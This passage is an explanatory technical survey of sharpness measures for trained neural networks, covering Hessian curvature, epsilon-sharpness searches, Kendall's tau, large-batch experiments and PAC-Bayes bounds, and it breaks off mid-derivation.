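# Sharpness measures for trained neural networks: PAC-Bayes bounds, epsilon-sharpness and where they disagree

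## What sharpness is and why it might bear on generalisation

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights to lower a loss, which measures how badly the network's outputs fit a set of labelled examples. Sharpness is how much the loss rises when the trained weights change slightly. The region around the weights is called flat if the loss barely rises and sharp if it rises steeply. Since the 1990s, researchers have suspected that networks in flat regions do better on data they have never seen. They now measure sharpness in several ways. Epsilon-sharpness uses the largest rise in loss within a small neighbourhood of the weights, while a PAC-Bayes bound averages the loss over random changes to the weights and uses the result to bound the error on unseen data.

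People hope to use a sharpness measure to learn about the generalisation gap, which is the error on unseen data minus the error on the training data. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, define the gap this way for classifiers, with error meaning the fraction of examples the network gets wrong. A network that misclassifies 2% of its training images and 9% of fresh ones has a gap of seven percentage points. A network can have a small gap and still perform poorly. For example, one that misclassifies 40% of its training images and 41% of fresh ones has a gap of one point. The gap equals the test error only when the training error is zero.

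Large networks often have enough weights to fit any labels, even random ones, so zero training error is common. Many settings of the weights can therefore fit the same training data perfectly but perform differently on new data. Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019) showed this in *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, using ResNet18, a standard image classifier, and CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled photographs. They first trained the network on altered copies of the photographs with random labels, then on the originals with the correct labels. It reached 100% training accuracy but only 56.0% test accuracy. The same network trained from an ordinary random start also reached 100% training accuracy, but its test accuracy was 84.8%. In the second stage, the network first trained on random labels moved a relative distance of only 0.21, compared with 0.95 for the network trained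 from a random start. This suggests that training changed the bad solution little more than was needed to fit the correct labels.

That case is contrived, and the damage nearly vanished when Liu and colleagues added two routine ingredients of training: random alterations of the images and a penalty on large weights. Ordinary choices can also open a difference, though a smaller one. Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016), in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, varied the batch size, the number of examples that go into each update of the weights. On CIFAR-100, a version of the task with a hundred classes, one of their networks reached 63.1% test accuracy with batches of 256 and 57.8% with batches of a tenth of the training set. Training accuracy was above 99% both times. (They use "generalization gap" for this drop from small to large batches, which is a different quantity from the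 one defined above.)

Each of these solutions is at least approximately a local minimum, a setting of the weights where the training loss is no higher than at nearby settings. The shape of the loss around a minimum might distinguish solutions that generalise well from those that generalise badly, even though the value of the loss at the minimum does not.

### Curvature, the Hessian and two ways to summarise it

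In a network with a single weight w, the loss near the minimum might be L(w) = ½aw², where a is the second derivative, or curvature. Shifting the weight by 0.1 from the minimum raises the loss by 0.005 if a is 1, and by 0.5 if a is 100. Both curves have the same lowest point, but the valley around it is much narrower when a is 100.

With more weights, the curvature depends on the direction of the shift. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives that records this, with one row and one column for each weight. At a minimum the slope is zero, so for a small shift d the rise in loss is approximately ½dᵀHd, where H is the Hessian. Consider two weights and the loss

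L(w₁, w₂) = 2.5w₁² + 4w₁w₂ + 2.5w₂².

Its Hessian has diagonal entries of 5 and off-diagonal entries of 4. Raising both weights by 0.1 raises the loss by 0.09. Raising one by 0.1 and lowering the other by 0.1 is a shift of the same length, but it raises the loss by only 0.01. These two directions are the eigenvectors of the Hessian, and the curvatures along them, 9 and 1, are its eigenvalues. The largest eigenvalue, 9, is the curvature in the steepest direction. The trace, 10, is the sum of the eigenvalues and also the sum of the diagonal entries. Moving either weight alone by 0.1 raises the loss by 0.025, so testing the weights one at a time would miss the steepest direction.

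A shift of length r raises the loss by at most about ½r² times the largest eigenvalue. Independent random noise of variance σ² on every weight raises it on average by about ½σ² times the trace. With σ = 0.1, the average rise in the example is 0.05, halfway between the two rises above. Both formulas are accurate only where the quadratic approximation is.

In real networks, the directions differ by far more than 9 to 1. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (Huang and Deng, 2026) describes the usual finding for trained deep networks as a few large eigenvalues and many others close to zero. Keskar and colleagues likewise found that the loss around their large-batch solutions rose steeply only within a small subspace, for example 5% of the whole space, and stayed relatively flat elsewhere. A sharp minimum is therefore rarely steep in every direction. The matrix is also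 usually too large to write down. With ten million weights it has 10¹⁴ entries, so practical measures must assess its eigenvalues, or the loss itself, indirectly.

### The description-length argument

The original argument for connecting the shape of the training loss to performance on data outside the training set came from coding theory. Hinton and van Camp (1993), in *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights*, imagined a sender who knows the inputs and correct outputs of a training set, and a receiver who knows only the inputs. The sender trains a network and transmits its weights, followed by the correction needed to turn the network's output into the right answer for each example. Under the minimum description length principle, the best model is the one that minimises the total number of bits for the weights and corrections. A network that memorises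 its examples needs fewer bits for corrections, but it may need so much detail in its weights that the total is no smaller.

The cost of a weight depends on how exactly the sender must state it. Hinton and van Camp let the weights be noisy. Sender and receiver agree in advance on a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution P for each weight, the prior. After training, the sender has a second Gaussian Q, the posterior, whose width is the imprecision allowed in that weight. The sender uses random bits to draw an exact value from Q and encodes it with P. Once the receiver has reconstructed the correct outputs, he can rerun the training, work out Q, and recover the random bits that picked the value. Those bits count as a refund, which gives the scheme its name, "bits back". The net cost is, on average, the KL divergence between Q and P, a measure of how far the posterior has moved from the prior:

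log(σ_P/σ_Q) + [σ_Q² − σ_P² + (μ_P − μ_Q)²] / (2σ_P²),

where μ and σ are the centre and width of each Gaussian. Natural logarithms give the cost in nats; dividing by 0.693 converts it to bits.

Suppose the prior has centre 0 and width 1, and training puts the weight at 1. If the weight must be specified to within a width of 0.01, describing it takes 6.6 bits. If a width of 0.1 is enough, it takes 3.3 bits, because making the width ten times larger removes one decimal digit, or about 3.3 bits. But noise in the weights also makes the outputs less accurate, so correcting them takes more bits. The larger width is therefore worthwhile only where the noise barely changes the loss, that is, in a flat direction.

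Hochreiter and Schmidhuber made flatness the target in *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima* (1994). Their fuller journal article, *Flat Minima* (1997), defines a flat minimum as a wide, unbroken region of weight settings across which the error hardly changes. In the 1994 version, they fix a tolerable error and draw a box around the trained weights within which the error stays tolerable. Half the length of each edge is the precision that the corresponding weight requires. The number of bits for the weights is minus the sum of the logarithms of these half-lengths, so a bigger box gives a shorter description. In the one-weight valleys above, if a rise of 0.005 is tolerable, the half-length is 0.1 for curvature 1 and 0.01 for curvature 100, so a hundredfold increase in curvature requires one more decimal digit.

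The bit count sums the logarithms of curvature over all directions, whereas the trace sums the curvatures themselves and the largest eigenvalue measures only the steepest direction. The trace and the largest eigenvalue are therefore only proxies for the bit count, and a few very steep directions affect the trace far more than they affect the number of bits. The prior also affects the bit count. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) applies the bits-back calculation to a whole region of similar networks, where the number of bits needed to describe the weights depends on both the region's volume and its distance from the origin, the centre of the prior. A wide region can therefore still take many bits to describe if it is far from the origin.

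Hochreiter and Schmidhuber supported the idea with experiments on small networks. In one, they used 200 noisy training points to teach networks which side of a line a point lay on. No method could misclassify fewer than 9.27% of cases. Ten conventionally trained networks had final error rates between 1.10 and 1.37 percentage points above that minimum. Ten networks trained from the same starting weights to find large boxes were at most 0.25 points above it. The right solution to this task was a very simple network, so a preference for simplicity was bound to help.

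The argument has two steps. The first goes from flatness to a short description, and is mostly routine once the prior and the way of writing the weights are fixed. The second goes from a short description to low test error, and the usefulness of every sharpness measure depends on it. To justify the second step, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber assumed that minima of the training error lie close to weights that suit the true relation between inputs and outputs, and that those good weights do not need exact values. If the second assumption fails, flat regions are the wrong place to look for good weights.

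Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, show how that can happen. They trained networks on 1%, 10% and 100% of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and then examined the loss of all three on the 1% subset alone, which all three fitted. The networks trained on more data did better on new digits, but they were sharper, occupying much smaller regions of low loss on the small subset. A natural reading is that their weights encoded real information about digits, which took more bits to describe than fitting the small subset could justify. The description-length argument then holds in a weaker, one-sided form, in which a short description may be a reason to expect a small generalisation gap, but a long one does not prove that the gap is large. When Fan and colleagues instead kept the dataset fixed and varied the batch size, larger regions did go with higher test accuracy.

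The first step also has problems in real networks, as opposed to toy ones. In *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (2018), Blier and Ollivier found that variational inference, the modern form of the noisy-weight code, gave very poor description lengths for deep networks. A simple incremental code, in which the network repeatedly predicts the next labels after training on the earlier ones, did far better. In *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026), Yang, Shi and colleagues built a complexity measure from an incremental code and found correlations above 0.9 with the generalisation error on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Even so, they say researchers debate whether simplicity arguments hold for networks with more weights than the data require. The two papers suggest that description length could be a good guide to generalisation while flatness around the final weights is a poor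 estimate of description length.

Another weakness of most flatness measures is that, unlike the KL divergence, they change when the same network is written in different coordinates, as *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh et al., 2017) points out.

### Proving, ranking and training

People put sharpness numbers to three uses, and evidence for one is often quoted in support of another.

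A number such as a sharpness measure can be used to prove that a network's true error lies below some limit, as in PAC-Bayes bounds. Such a bound is useful only if the theorem holds and the limit is low enough to be informative. Jiang and colleagues judged in 2019 that almost all existing bounds were vacuous on the deep learning tasks of the time, meaning that they ruled nothing out. Even a valid, informative bound can rank networks in the wrong order. If one network has a true error of 4% and a proven limit of 30%, and another has a true error of 6% and a limit of 25%, both proofs are correct, but the worse network has the lower limit.

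Ranking trained networks requires only that those with lower sharpness have smaller generalisation gaps, so a measure can rank them correctly without bounding any network's error. The ranking can also be correct when sharpness has no effect on the gap. If large batches both raise sharpness and widen the gap, the two will rise together even when neither affects the other, and the ranking may fail when the networks differ in depth or learning rate instead.

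Sharpness measures can also be used in training, as quantities to reduce. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), for example, lowers the loss at a nearby point where it is high, instead of at the current weights. This use succeeds only if the intervention improves test error, which a correlation among trained networks cannot establish. Conversely, a measure may predict generalisation well even if penalising it doesn't help. The penalty may make the loss harder to minimise, or, as Jiang and colleagues note, it may add nothing because ordinary training already keeps the measure low.

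### Kendall's tau

Claims about ranking need a score, and the usual one is Kendall's tau. It compares two orderings of the same networks, pair by pair. Take four networks with these invented values:

| Network | Sharpness | Generalisation gap |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2% |
| B | 2 | 5% |
| C | 3 | 4% |
| D | 4 | 9% |

Four networks make six pairs. In five of them the sharper network also has the larger gap, but C is sharper than B and has a smaller gap. Tau is the number of pairs on which the two rankings agree minus the number on which they disagree, divided by the total number of pairs, which gives (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. Tau is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones.

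When there are no ties, the share of pairs in the right order is (1 + tau)/2. A tau of 0.67 means 83% of pairs are in the right order, and a tau of 0.3 means 65%, compared with 50% for guessing. Tau ignores the size of the differences, so it would be the same if D's gap were 60% instead of 9%. It is also unreliable for small collections of networks. Four networks can be ranked in 24 ways, and four of those rankings have at most one pair out of order, so a measure unrelated to generalisation would score 0.67 or better one time in six.

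## Measuring epsilon-sharpness: the worst loss near the trained weights

Most versions of epsilon-sharpness start from the definition that Keskar and colleagues used in their study of batch size. They draw a box around the trained weights w, inside which weight number i can move up or down by at most ε(|wᵢ| + 1). If L(w) is the training loss at w and L_max is the highest loss anywhere in the box, the sharpness is

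100 × (L_max − L(w)) / (1 + L(w)).

The box is wider for larger weights, and the added 1 lets a weight of zero move too. Most weights in a large network are far smaller than 1, so the box is usually close to a cube with half-width ε. Dividing by 1 + L(w) lowers the score of networks that fit the training data badly. When the training loss is near zero, the score is about 100 times the rise in loss.

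The two-weight loss from the previous section, 2.5w₁² + 4w₁w₂ + 2.5w₂², has its minimum at zero, so with ε = 0.1 the box is a square of half-width 0.1. The loss is highest at the two corners where both weights move in the same direction. It rises by 0.09 there, which gives a sharpness of 9.

Keskar and colleagues also measured sharpness in a random subspace, because they could not search the full box accurately and did not want to be misled by a high loss that occurs only in a tiny subspace. They generate a random matrix A with one row per weight and 100 columns, move the weights from w to w + Az, and choose the 100 numbers in z to maximize the loss. Each zᵢ can range over ±ε(|(A⁺w)ᵢ| + 1), where A⁺, the pseudo-inverse of A, converts the weights into subspace coordinates. Searching over 100 numbers is much easier than over millions. But if only a few directions are steep, 100 random ones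 will mostly miss them, and the lengths of A's columns affect how far the weights move. Subspace scores are therefore comparable only with others computed the same way.

Dinh and colleagues replaced the box with a Euclidean ball, which contains every shift of length at most ε. In the two-weight example with ε = 0.1, the worst shift raises both weights by 0.071. This raises the loss by 0.045, so the sharpness is 4.5, half the value for the box. The ball is easier to analyse because the worst rise inside it has a simple formula.

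### The link to the largest eigenvalue

With a term added for the slope, the quadratic approximation from the previous section becomes

L(w + d) ≈ L(w) + gᵀd + ½dᵀHd,

where g is the gradient, the vector of slopes. At a minimum g is zero. Write d as a sum of steps c₁, c₂, … along the eigenvectors of H, with eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, …. Then dᵀHd = λ₁c₁² + λ₂c₂² + …, and the squares of the steps add up to at most ε². The sum is largest when the whole shift lies along the steepest eigenvector, so the worst rise in the ball is

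½ε² × (largest eigenvalue).

In the example, ½ × 0.01 × 9 = 0.045, as before. Dinh and colleagues' measure divides this by 1 + L(w).

For the box, the formula gives only a lower bound. A cube of half-width ε contains the ball of radius ε, so its worst rise is at least ½ε² times the largest eigenvalue. It is also at least ½ε² times the trace, which is the average rise over the cube's corners (0.05 in the example). For a network with many weights, the trace can be far larger than the largest eigenvalue, so sharpness in a box partly reflects the total curvature. The corners are also far from the centre, about 3.2 away for a cube of half-width 0.001 with ten million weights.

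Real training often stops before the gradient reaches zero. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023) showed in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* that the slope then dominates for a small enough radius ε, and the worst rise in loss is approximately ε times the length of the gradient for a ball, or ε times the sum of the absolute slopes for a cube. Suppose a one-weight network has loss 50w², with a curvature of 100, and training stops at w = 0.001, where the slope is 0.1. A shift of 0.01 raises the loss by 0.006, of which curvature contributes 0.005. A shift of 0.0001 raises it by about 0.00001, and 95% of that comes from the slope. In this example the two contributions are equal at a radius of 2 × slope / curvature, or 0.002. A sharpness value computed at a much smaller radius mainly indicates how far training was from finished, so the length of the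 gradient is worth reporting next to it.

The largest eigenvalue is itself a common sharpness measure. The standard way to compute it is power iteration, which multiplies a random vector v by H, rescales the result to length 1 and repeats. The component along the steepest direction grows fastest, so vᵀHv approaches the largest eigenvalue. Starting from (1, 0) in the two-weight example, the estimates are 5, then 8.90, then 8.999. Automatic differentiation can compute Hv without forming H. Power iteration finds the eigenvalue with the largest absolute value, so a negative result means the weights are not at a minimum.

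*Momentum Streams for Optimizer-Inspired Transformers* (2026) uses this method on language models. It tests every network on the same batches of data and switches to a slower implementation of attention because the fast ones do not support second derivatives. According to *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues, 2026), the computation can take hundreds of iterations and may fail to converge, so most studies have stayed with networks of around ten million weights.

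### Box or ball, and how large

A value of ε means little without the shape of the neighbourhood and the type of network. In their CIFAR-10 experiments on ResNet-18, Andriushchenko and colleagues used balls with radii of 0.25 to 2 and cubes with half-widths of 0.0005 to 0.004. For vision transformers, another type of image network, the half-widths were fifty times smaller, from 0.00001 to 0.00008. The researchers compare only networks with the same architecture, evaluated on the same training examples, because changing either changes the loss surface.

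The radius should be large enough for curvature to outweigh the remaining slope, but small enough that the result still describes the neighbourhood of the minimum. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026) reports that eigenvalue-based measures and versions computed over a finite distance can differ substantially in how well they explain generalisation. So the largest eigenvalue is not a safe substitute for epsilon-sharpness at an ordinary radius, even though the two agree as the radius shrinks to zero.

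The radius can change the sign of the correlation between sharpness and test error. Andriushchenko and colleagues measured this correlation with Kendall's tau for well-trained ResNet-18 networks. With a cube, tau stayed at 0.29 or 0.30 as the half-width grew eightfold. With adaptive sharpness, which disturbs each weight in proportion to its size, and a box-shaped neighbourhood, tau rose from −0.36 at a radius of 0.001 to 0.26 at 0.008. Someone who chose the radius after seeing the test errors could have reported either sign. Researchers should fix the radius in advance or report results for several radii.

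### Searching for the worst point

No practical method finds the exact maximum loss over millions of weights. Any loss found inside the neighbourhood is a lower bound on that maximum, so a weak search makes the network look flatter than it is.

The search that needs the least computation takes a single step. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* (Foret et al., 2020) uses it during training to find a new high-loss point near the weights at every update. For a ball, the method rescales the gradient to length ε and adds it to the weights. For a cube, the corresponding step moves every weight by ε in the direction that increases the loss. A single step works during training, when the gradient is substantial, but not at a minimum, where the gradient is zero and gives no direction to move in.

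Projected gradient ascent starts from a random point in the neighbourhood and takes many steps uphill along the gradient. Whenever a step lands outside the neighbourhood, the method returns to the nearest allowed point, and it keeps the highest loss found. The random start matters because the gradient close to a well-trained minimum is weak. Jiang and colleagues found gradient ascent extremely inefficient until they added noise to move the weights away from the flat region around the minimum.

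The result also depends on the step size, and the best step size can differ between networks, so a ranking made with a single step size may partly reflect how well the search worked on each network. For this reason, Andriushchenko and colleagues used Auto-PGD, a method first designed to find small changes to images that fool a classifier. It adds momentum to each step. At set checkpoints, if progress has stalled, it halves the step size and returns to the best point found so far. They used 20 steps, and increasing this to 50, 100 or 200 did not visibly change the measured sharpness of their ResNet-18 networks.

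Keskar and colleagues used ten iterations of L-BFGS-B, a general optimiser for problems with box limits, and said that the cost of evaluating the loss forced them to stop there. Ten iterations may or may not be enough, and the same doubt applies to any new measurement. Several checks can expose a weak search:

- Run it for several times as many steps, on at least a few of the networks, including the flattest and the sharpest. The value should barely change.
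- Repeat it from different random starts. If the results vary widely, most runs are falling short, and the largest value is the best estimate.
- Compare it with points that are easy to find. For a ball, move a distance ε each way along the steepest eigenvector, and for a cube, try some random corners. If any of these has a higher loss than the search found, the search has failed.
- Repeat it with a larger radius. The larger neighbourhood contains the smaller one, so the true maximum cannot fall.

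Doubling the radius provides another check, because the rise in loss should roughly quadruple where curvature dominates and double where the slope does. If the loss is convex, meaning that it curves upwards everywhere in the neighbourhood, the rise must at least double. Keskar and colleagues published scores for ε = 0.0005 and ε = 0.001, which allow this comparison. For their deep CIFAR-10 network, the score rose by a factor of 4.2 after small-batch training and 5.3 after large-batch training, which is plausible. But for a speech network trained with small batches, it rose only from 0.90 to 1.39, and for an MNIST network trained with large batches, the score in the random subspace rose only from 9.17 to 9.22. An incomplete search is a more likely explanation than a non-convex loss, because a score of 9 means the loss rose by only about 0.09 and had plenty of room to climb further.

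### The whole training set or small batches

Sharpness also depends on which examples the loss includes. If it includes the whole training set, a single shift of the weights has to raise the average loss over all the examples. Foret and colleagues gave the name m-sharpness to an alternative that finds a separate worst shift for each batch of m examples and averages the rises. If the batches divide up the training set, m-sharpness is never lower than sharpness on the whole set, because each batch gets its own worst shift. Values for different m are therefore not comparable.

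They also measure different things. At a minimum of the whole training loss, the batch gradients cancel out, but each can still be far from zero. For a small radius, m-sharpness is then approximately ε times the average length of the batch gradients, so it measures how much these gradients differ from one another rather than the curvature. *Unveiling m-Sharpness Through the Structure of Stochastic Gradient Noise* (2025) makes a related argument about training, attributing the implicit pressure towards flatter regions in several variants of SAM to this gradient noise.

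The measured sharpness can also depend on how the training data is divided into batches. *VASSO* (2025) gives an example with four training examples and one weight. With one pairing, the losses in each pair cancel, so shifting the weight changes neither batch's loss and the sharpness is zero everywhere. With another pairing, one batch has the loss w − w² and the other w² − w, and the sharpness is positive. Andriushchenko and colleagues define m-sharpness as an average over randomly drawn batches, which removes the dependence on any one division but leaves sampling error. Comparisons between networks should therefore use the same batches.

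The measurements used 1,024 CIFAR-10 training images, without data augmentation, in eight batches of 128. With 20 steps per batch, one measurement takes about 160 gradient computations. Varying the batch size m from 16 to 128 changed the sharpness values only slightly and did not change their trend with test error. This suggests that m matters less than the radius, at least over that range and for those networks.

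### Fixing the damage instead of the radius

With a fixed radius, some networks in a varied collection may barely get worse while others fail completely. Jiang and colleagues, who compared thousands of networks, instead fix the error limit and find the largest radius α at which the worst training error is no more than 10%. They define sharpness as 1/α², so a network whose error can pass 10% after a small shift in its weights gets a high value.

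If α were the largest radius at which the loss rises by at most D anywhere in the ball, and the ball were small enough for the quadratic approximation to hold, then α would satisfy ½α²λ = D, where λ is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian. Then 1/α² = λ/(2D), so the inverse form would rank networks in the same order as λ. The orders can differ in practice, because weights that reach an error rate of 10% may lie well outside the region where the approximation holds.

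The search for α uses bisection:

1. Choose a radius that is certainly too small and one that is certainly too large, and try the midpoint.
2. Add random noise to the weights and run gradient ascent within that radius. The ascent raises the cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers, because the error rate itself has no useful gradient.
3. Measure the training error at the resulting point. If it is above the limit, the midpoint becomes the new upper end of the range. Otherwise it becomes the lower end.
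4. Repeat until the error is close enough to the limit or the range is narrow enough.

Ten rounds narrow the range by a factor of about a thousand, but each round requires a full search. A weak search misses bad points at every round, which makes the tolerated radius too large and understates the sharpness.

Bisection assumes that the measured error rate rises with the radius. The true maximum never falls as the radius grows, but the measured rate may, because the search is inexact and maximizes the cross-entropy, while the limit applies to the error rate. Jiang and colleagues report that the assumption held for almost all their networks.

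Their pseudocode differs from the definition in two ways. It compares the change in accuracy with the limit, whereas the definition limits the training error itself. The two differ if the network already misclassifies some training examples. The pseudocode also shrinks the weight vector whenever it is longer than the radius, but the definition limits the shift away from the trained weights, so an implementation should shrink the shift instead.

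Kalra and colleagues use a search of this kind that needs much less computation, which makes it practical for large language models. They search only along the direction of the next training update, doubling or halving the step size to bracket the smallest step that raises the loss, then narrowing the range by bisection. If that step size is η, the "critical sharpness" is 2/η. For a single weight w with loss ½aw², a gradient step of size η changes w to (1 − ηa)w, which raises the loss only if ηa is more than 2, so the critical sharpness equals the curvature, a. With many weights and ordinary gradient descent, it is a weighted average of the eigenvalues, under the quadratic approximation, and so never exceeds the largest one. The search needs only five or six evaluations of the loss and no second derivatives, and they applied it to models with up to seven billion weights.

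The same calculation explains why curvature depends on the learning rate, the size of the steps in training. Kalra and colleagues describe the well-documented pattern in which the largest eigenvalue rises during training to about 2 divided by the learning rate, then stays near that value. A difference between the largest eigenvalues of two networks trained at different learning rates may therefore reflect little more than the difference in learning rate.

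### The large-batch experiment

Keskar and colleagues designed their measure to explain why large batches tend to produce worse networks. They trained six networks on images and speech with Adam, a standard optimiser, using batches of either 256 examples or 10% of the training set. They trained each network five times at each batch size, from different random starts, until the loss stopped improving. The sharpness values below are averages for the full box with ε = 0.001.

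| Network and data | Test accuracy, batch 256 | Test accuracy, batch 10% | Sharpness, batch 256 | Sharpness, batch 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 98.03% | 97.81% | 1.23 | 205.14 |
| Fully connected, TIMIT (speech) | 64.02% | 59.45% | 1.39 | 310.64 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 80.04% | 77.26% | 28.58 | 707.23 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 89.24% | 87.26% | 8.68 | 925.32 |
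| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 49.58% | 46.45% | 29.85 | 258.75 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 63.08% | 57.81% | 12.83 | 421.84 |

Large batches gave sharper solutions and lower test accuracy than small batches for all six networks. Sharpness differed by a factor of about 9 to over 200, far more than the variation between runs. For the deep CIFAR-10 network, the small-batch score of 8.68 means that the loss at the worst point in the box is about 0.09 higher than at the trained weights. The large-batch score of 925.32 means a rise of more than 9. Guessing evenly among ten classes gives a loss of only 2.3, so the network at that point was confidently wrong. In the random 100-dimensional subspace, which largely misses the few steep directions, the scores were 0.95 for small batches and 25.09 for large ones, a smaller ratio.

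A larger rise in sharpness does not predict a larger fall in accuracy. Sharpness rose 167-fold on MNIST, where accuracy fell by only 0.22 points, and about 9-fold on the shallow CIFAR-100 network, where accuracy fell by 3.13 points. Across the six networks, Kendall's tau between the sharpness ratio and the fall in accuracy is −0.2. Six networks on four datasets are far too few for a firm conclusion. The experiment supports only the claim that sharpness and test accuracy both change with batch size when everything else stays the same.

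Another of their experiments fits the idea that flatness helps. They trained networks with small batches, saved the weights after each pass through the data, and continued training from each saved point with large batches. The large-batch runs that started from later weights ended at flatter and more accurate solutions than those that started from earlier ones. Once small-batch training had reached a flat region, large-batch training apparently stayed there.

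Keskar and colleagues' attempts to fix large-batch training fit the idea less well. When they trained with shifted, rotated and reflected images, the deep CIFAR-10 network reached 90.26% with large batches, slightly above the 89.82% for small ones. Its sharpness was still 468.65, about fifty times the small-batch value in the table. For the speech network, they tried a method that keeps the weights close to their previous values at each update. Test accuracy rose from 59.45% to 61.94%, while sharpness tripled from 310.64 to 928.40. They concluded that such methods do not completely remedy the problem, since the solutions remain sharp, but the results also show that accuracy can recover without any return to flatness.

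### More updates instead of smaller batches

Hoffer, Hubara and Soudry (2017), in *Train longer, generalize better*, instead attributed the drop in accuracy to larger batches giving fewer weight updates. For the same number of passes through the data, batches of 4,096 give one update for every 32 with batches of 128. Training until the loss stops improving does not remove this difference, because test accuracy can keep improving at a high learning rate long after the training and validation errors seem to have levelled off.

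They raised the learning rate in proportion to the square root of the batch size, so that the random part of each update kept the same scale. They computed the statistics for batch normalisation, a layer that rescales its inputs using averages over the batch, on small groups of 128 examples. They also trained the large-batch network for longer, until it had made as many updates as the small-batch one. For ResNet-44 on CIFAR-10, validation accuracy was 92.83% with small batches and 86.10% with large ones. The higher learning rate raised the large-batch accuracy to 89.30%, the smaller normalisation groups then raised it to 90.50%, and the additional updates to 93.07%. The adjusted large-batch training did better than small-batch training on five of the six combinations of network and dataset in their main comparison, and was 0.13 points behind on the sixth.

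So large batches do not inherently generalise worse, and a causal account that begins with batch size has to include the number of updates and the learning rate. Hoffer and colleagues did not measure sharpness, so their experiments cannot show whether it is part of the cause. More updates might improve test accuracy by leading the weights to flatter regions. Hoffer and colleagues suggest something similar. They assume that flat minima matter and argue informally that the weights have to travel far to reach a wide minimum, while the distance travelled grows only with the logarithm of the number of updates. Or more updates might improve accuracy in some other way and change sharpness as a side effect. If their adjusted large-batch networks were both accurate and sharp, flatness would not be necessary for the improvement, but if the networks were flat, either explanation could still be right.

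Later work confirms that batch size affects curvature, though often much less than in the 2016 experiment. In *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026), the largest eigenvalue of a small fully connected network settled at about 191 with batches of 50 and 207 with batches of 1,000. *Exact information accounting for SGD methods* (2026) found a larger difference in ResNet-20, where the largest eigenvalue was 94 after training with batches of 32 and 613 with batches of 8,192. The sharper networks also had a larger gap between test and training loss, 0.399 against 0.229.

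But sharpness and the gap were uncorrelated across 20 networks in the same study trained with one batch size and different random seeds. Changing the seed may produce too little variation for a relationship to appear. A comparison of optimisers is stronger evidence against the link, because the relationship reversed. The largest eigenvalue was 960 to 1,097 for plain stochastic gradient descent, without momentum, and 158 to 202 for the other optimisers, yet plain stochastic gradient descent had the smallest gap.

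## Computing a PAC-Bayes bound from random noise on the weights

A PAC-Bayes bound averages the loss over random shifts of the weights, so computing it doesn't require searching for the worst shift. The bound also depends on how far the weights are from a reference point. It applies to a randomised network, which adds fresh noise to its weights each time it classifies an example.

### The theorem

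The prior P and the posterior Q are distributions over the network's weights, as in Hinton and van Camp's coding scheme. The prior must not depend on the training data, but the posterior can depend on it in any way. Q is usually the distribution obtained by adding random noise to the trained weights, and despite its name, it need not come from Bayes' rule. The KL divergence KL(Q‖P) is the average of ln(q(v)/p(v)) over weights v drawn from Q, where q and p are the densities of Q and P. It is zero when P and Q are identical, and large when Q concentrates on weights that were improbable under P.

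Suppose the m training examples are independent draws from the same source as future examples, and choose a small failure probability δ. In the form that Jiang and colleagues use, the theorem is that with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training set, every posterior Q satisfies

true error ≤ training error + √[(KL(Q‖P) + ln(m/δ)) / (2(m − 1))].

Both errors are averages over networks drawn from Q. *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning* (Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and colleagues, 2017) splits the training error on the right-hand side of the bound into the training error of the original network and the expected sharpness, which is the average rise in training error that the noise causes. A flat minimum has low expected sharpness, but the bound can still be high if the KL divergence is large.

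### Why the theorem holds

Let Δ(v) be the amount by which the true error of a network with weights v exceeds its training error, or zero if it does not. The proof bounds the average of Δ(v)² over weights v drawn from Q.

1. **Change of measure.** For any function f of the weights, the average of f under Q is at most KL(Q‖P) plus the logarithm of the average of e^f under P. Take f = 2(m − 1)Δ², and let Z be the average of e^f under P. Then the average of 2(m − 1)Δ² under Q is at most KL(Q‖P) + ln Z.
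2. **Exponential moment.** For fixed weights v, the training error is an average of m independent outcomes. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that Δ(v) exceeds x is at most e^(−2mx²). It follows by integration that e^f has an average of at most m over all possible training sets. The prior is the same for every training set, so averaging over P as well does not change this limit, and the average of Z is also at most m.
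3. **Markov's inequality.** A positive quantity with an average of at most m exceeds m/δ with probability at most δ. So ln Z is at most ln(m/δ) with probability at least 1 − δ.
4. **Square root.** The average of Δ² under Q is now at most (KL(Q‖P) + ln(m/δ)) / (2(m − 1)). The square of an average never exceeds the average of the squares, so the average of Δ is at most the square root of this.

The change of measure holds for all posteriors at once, so Q can depend on the data without adding a term to the bound. The second step fails if the prior depends on the training set.

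A tighter version of the theorem appears in Dziugaite and Roy (2017), *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*. It measures the difference between a training error q and a true error p by

kl(q‖p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)),

and limits this to (KL(Q‖P) + ln(m/δ)) / (m − 1). The bound is the largest p that satisfies the limit, which a few steps of bisection or Newton's method will find. The square-root version follows because kl(q‖p) is at least 2(q − p)². The two differ most when the training error is near zero. If q is zero and the limit is 0.02, the tighter version gives a bound of 0.02 and the square-root version gives 0.10.

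### Gaussian noise and the trace

The simplest choice adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every trained weight. The posterior then has its centre at the trained weights w. Give the prior the same σ and a centre at the reference point w₀. In the one-weight formula for the KL divergence from the first section, the terms that compare the widths then vanish, which leaves the squared distance between the two centres divided by 2σ². Adding this up over all the weights gives

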